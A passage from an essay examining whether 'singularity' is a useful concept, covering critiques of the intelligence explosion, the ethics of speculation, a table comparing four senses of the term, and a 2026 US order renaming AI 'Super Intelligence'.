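4. Resources and physical laws set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks.

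Thorstad also finds the positive case weak. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines, but his only example was Alan Turing and the computer. Even if that example works, it concerns one moment at the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom relied on Moore's law and assumed that a roughly constant research effort kept it going. But Thorstad reports that research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that firms made up for this by spending far more.

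That figure is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it seems. At one doubling every two years, the period contains about 21.5 doublings, so an 18-fold increase means each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14). If programs running on the chips had done all the research, each doubling of the chips' power would also have doubled the research workforce, and each doubling would have taken only 57 percent as long as the one before (1.14/2). Progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include this difficulty.

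The example leaves out the years it takes to build a chip factory, so bottlenecks are a better objection than scarce ideas. The bottleneck objection is weaker for software improvements, which need no new factory. Recent gains of around 200 percent a year make it hard to believe Thorstad's suggestion that algorithms might already be close to the best possible.

His evidence from chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so if a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. Defenders of the explosion have the same problem, because they can't say that intelligence will grow a thousandfold until they choose a scale on which that means something.

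*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test that also runs into this problem. Researchers would estimate the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 percent. If the figure stays above 1 for a sustained period and no physical limit prevents it, runaway growth is possible. If the figure never exceeds 1 and the physical limits hold, there is no singularity. For the chess program, the figure is 0 if capability means its rating and 1 if it means its odds. The test could refute a specific claim about a given measure, but people would have to agree on the measure beforehand.

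Thorstad claims that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, not that one is physically impossible. If an explosion seems less likely, he says, arguments that AI could destroy humanity would have to explain how less powerful systems could do it and why people would not have time to respond. He adds that plans to share out the enormous profits of AI companies would still make sense but would be less urgent. Separating the concept's parts lets readers accept or reject these consequences one at a time.

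### Whether speculation deserves the effort

A testable concept may still be a poor use of people's time. In *If and Then* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to arguments about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement that begin with "if" and end as though the "if" had come true. For example, one can reasonably say that if medicine ever conquered ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some writers go on to accuse anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder now. Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce, and that people who spent it on incredible futures would have less for current technologies.

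The British philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that the worry about speculation was a distraction. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever does most for the things that matter, even if it is not the most current or most likely issue. Avoiding everything speculative, in her view, would leave scientists to work without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

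Nordmann is right that leaving out the "ifs" makes a speculative conclusion seem certain. If a conclusion depends on five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, its chance is only about 3 percent. But Roache is right that an unlikely event can deserve attention. A 3 percent chance of fire is a very good reason to insure a house, and the owner can do so without assuming the fire will happen. Her rule still requires some idea of how likely an outcome is, how much is at stake and what anyone could do about it. A concept that rules nothing out gives no basis for estimating any of these, so speculation about it is hard to defend even by Roache's standard.

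### Four senses of "singularity"

The six tests give different results for the four senses that matter most in this debate.

| Test | Accelerating growth | Intelligence explosion | Infinite progress | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has separable parts | Yes. Technology can speed up without wages or output doing so | Yes. The quantity, the acceleration and the break in history | Yes. The growth law can hold until shortly before the date | Yes, if people keep it apart from superintelligence |
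| Excludes some outcomes | Yes, given a rate and a date | Yes, given an agreed scale of intelligence | Yes. It excludes any finite value on the date | Only if someone names a question and a baseline |
| Leads to questions and successful predictions | Many questions, but mixed results | Many questions, but few results so far | Good questions, but the literal prediction fails | Yes for the weather, not yet for superhuman minds |
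| Is more exact and fruitful than the loose notion | Yes | In part | Yes, as a simplification | Yes for chaotic systems |
| Exposes assumptions | Yes. How easily can machines replace workers? | Yes. How hard is the next improvement? | Yes. How strong is the feedback? | Seldom, because few people have modelled it |
| Works without the word | "Growth will pass 20% a year by 2060" | "AI will design better AI at ever shorter intervals" | "Population will be infinite in November 2026" | "No forecast of this price beyond 2030 will beat a guess" |

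Infinite progress is still a useful concept, though almost nobody believes it will happen. The date on which the doomsday formula predicted an infinite population has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) allows for a strong acceleration while holding that output can never be infinite, and economists can use an infinity in a model to find out what would cause such an acceleration. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating only data or only capital cannot produce runaway growth, even though data never wears out, but accumulating both makes output infinite in finite time. People can then look for this feedback loop between data and capital.

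The prediction horizon is the clearest example of how the wording of a claim can determine how well it does on these tests. A claim about the horizon does well if it specifies a question, a date and a baseline, but fails nearly every test otherwise.

### Concepts, events and better words

Vinge's critics ran into this problem in 1998. When Yudkowsky asked on 11 September for a specific model of Vinge's idea, Hanson answered that he had hoped Vinge would supply one. If Vinge did not, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge "hasn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis". He did not want to use Yudkowsky's model instead, because its assumptions were unusual and people would spend their time working out what Yudkowsky meant.

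Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was treating the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind. Yudkowsky saw it as a real event that happens to a civilisation, and thought Vinge had noticed it rather than invented it, so a sound analysis by anyone would be enough. Five days later Hanson gave up because he had decided that Vinge's concept was not specific enough to keep a discussion focused.

Yudkowsky's distinction works well for things that people can point to. Chemists who disagreed about what water was could still study the same glass of it. Nobody can point to a future event, so only a description can establish that two people are arguing about the same one. Yudkowsky therefore answered Hanson better when he asked for a specific model than when he appealed to the event itself.

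Others blamed the word itself, including the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton, who had published an electronic edition of one of Vinge's novels. His blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* argued that the term was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. He wanted a metaphor that combined a blind corner with acceleration. From 2004 onwards, his readers suggested alternatives including "the Spike", "technological phase change", "tipping point" and "the Emergence". One reader objected that if AI improved itself fast enough, people might later be able to identify the precise period in which everything changed, such as 75.8 hours, and "Singularity" would then fit quite well.

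The suggested names describe different kinds of change. "Spike" refers to speed, "phase change" means that new rules apply, and "tipping point" means that a small cause has a large effect. People have to decide what is supposed to happen before they can choose among these names, and after that the choice matters much less. For example, physicists kept the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they had split the atom.

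A name can also stop being useful because it comes to cover too much. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the American government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The term did not yet have a legal definition, and according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one.

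*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, after Trump had renamed it "superintelligence". Trump defended the change by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." But AI companies usually keep the word for something hypothetical. The article also reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon. In the government's sense of the term, it arrived decades ago, since even a simple spam filter that learns from examples is a form of AI.

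If one AI system in a thousand were superintelligent in the older sense, learning that a particular system was superintelligent would provide log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, of information. If the term covers all AI, learning that a system is superintelligent provides no information about which kind of AI it is. The broader meaning could also complicate a law that banned superintelligence until scientists could show it was safe, because a court might have to decide whether the ban covered chatbots. The drafters could avoid this by replacing the word with "AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task", but they would still have to say which tasks count and who measures the performance.
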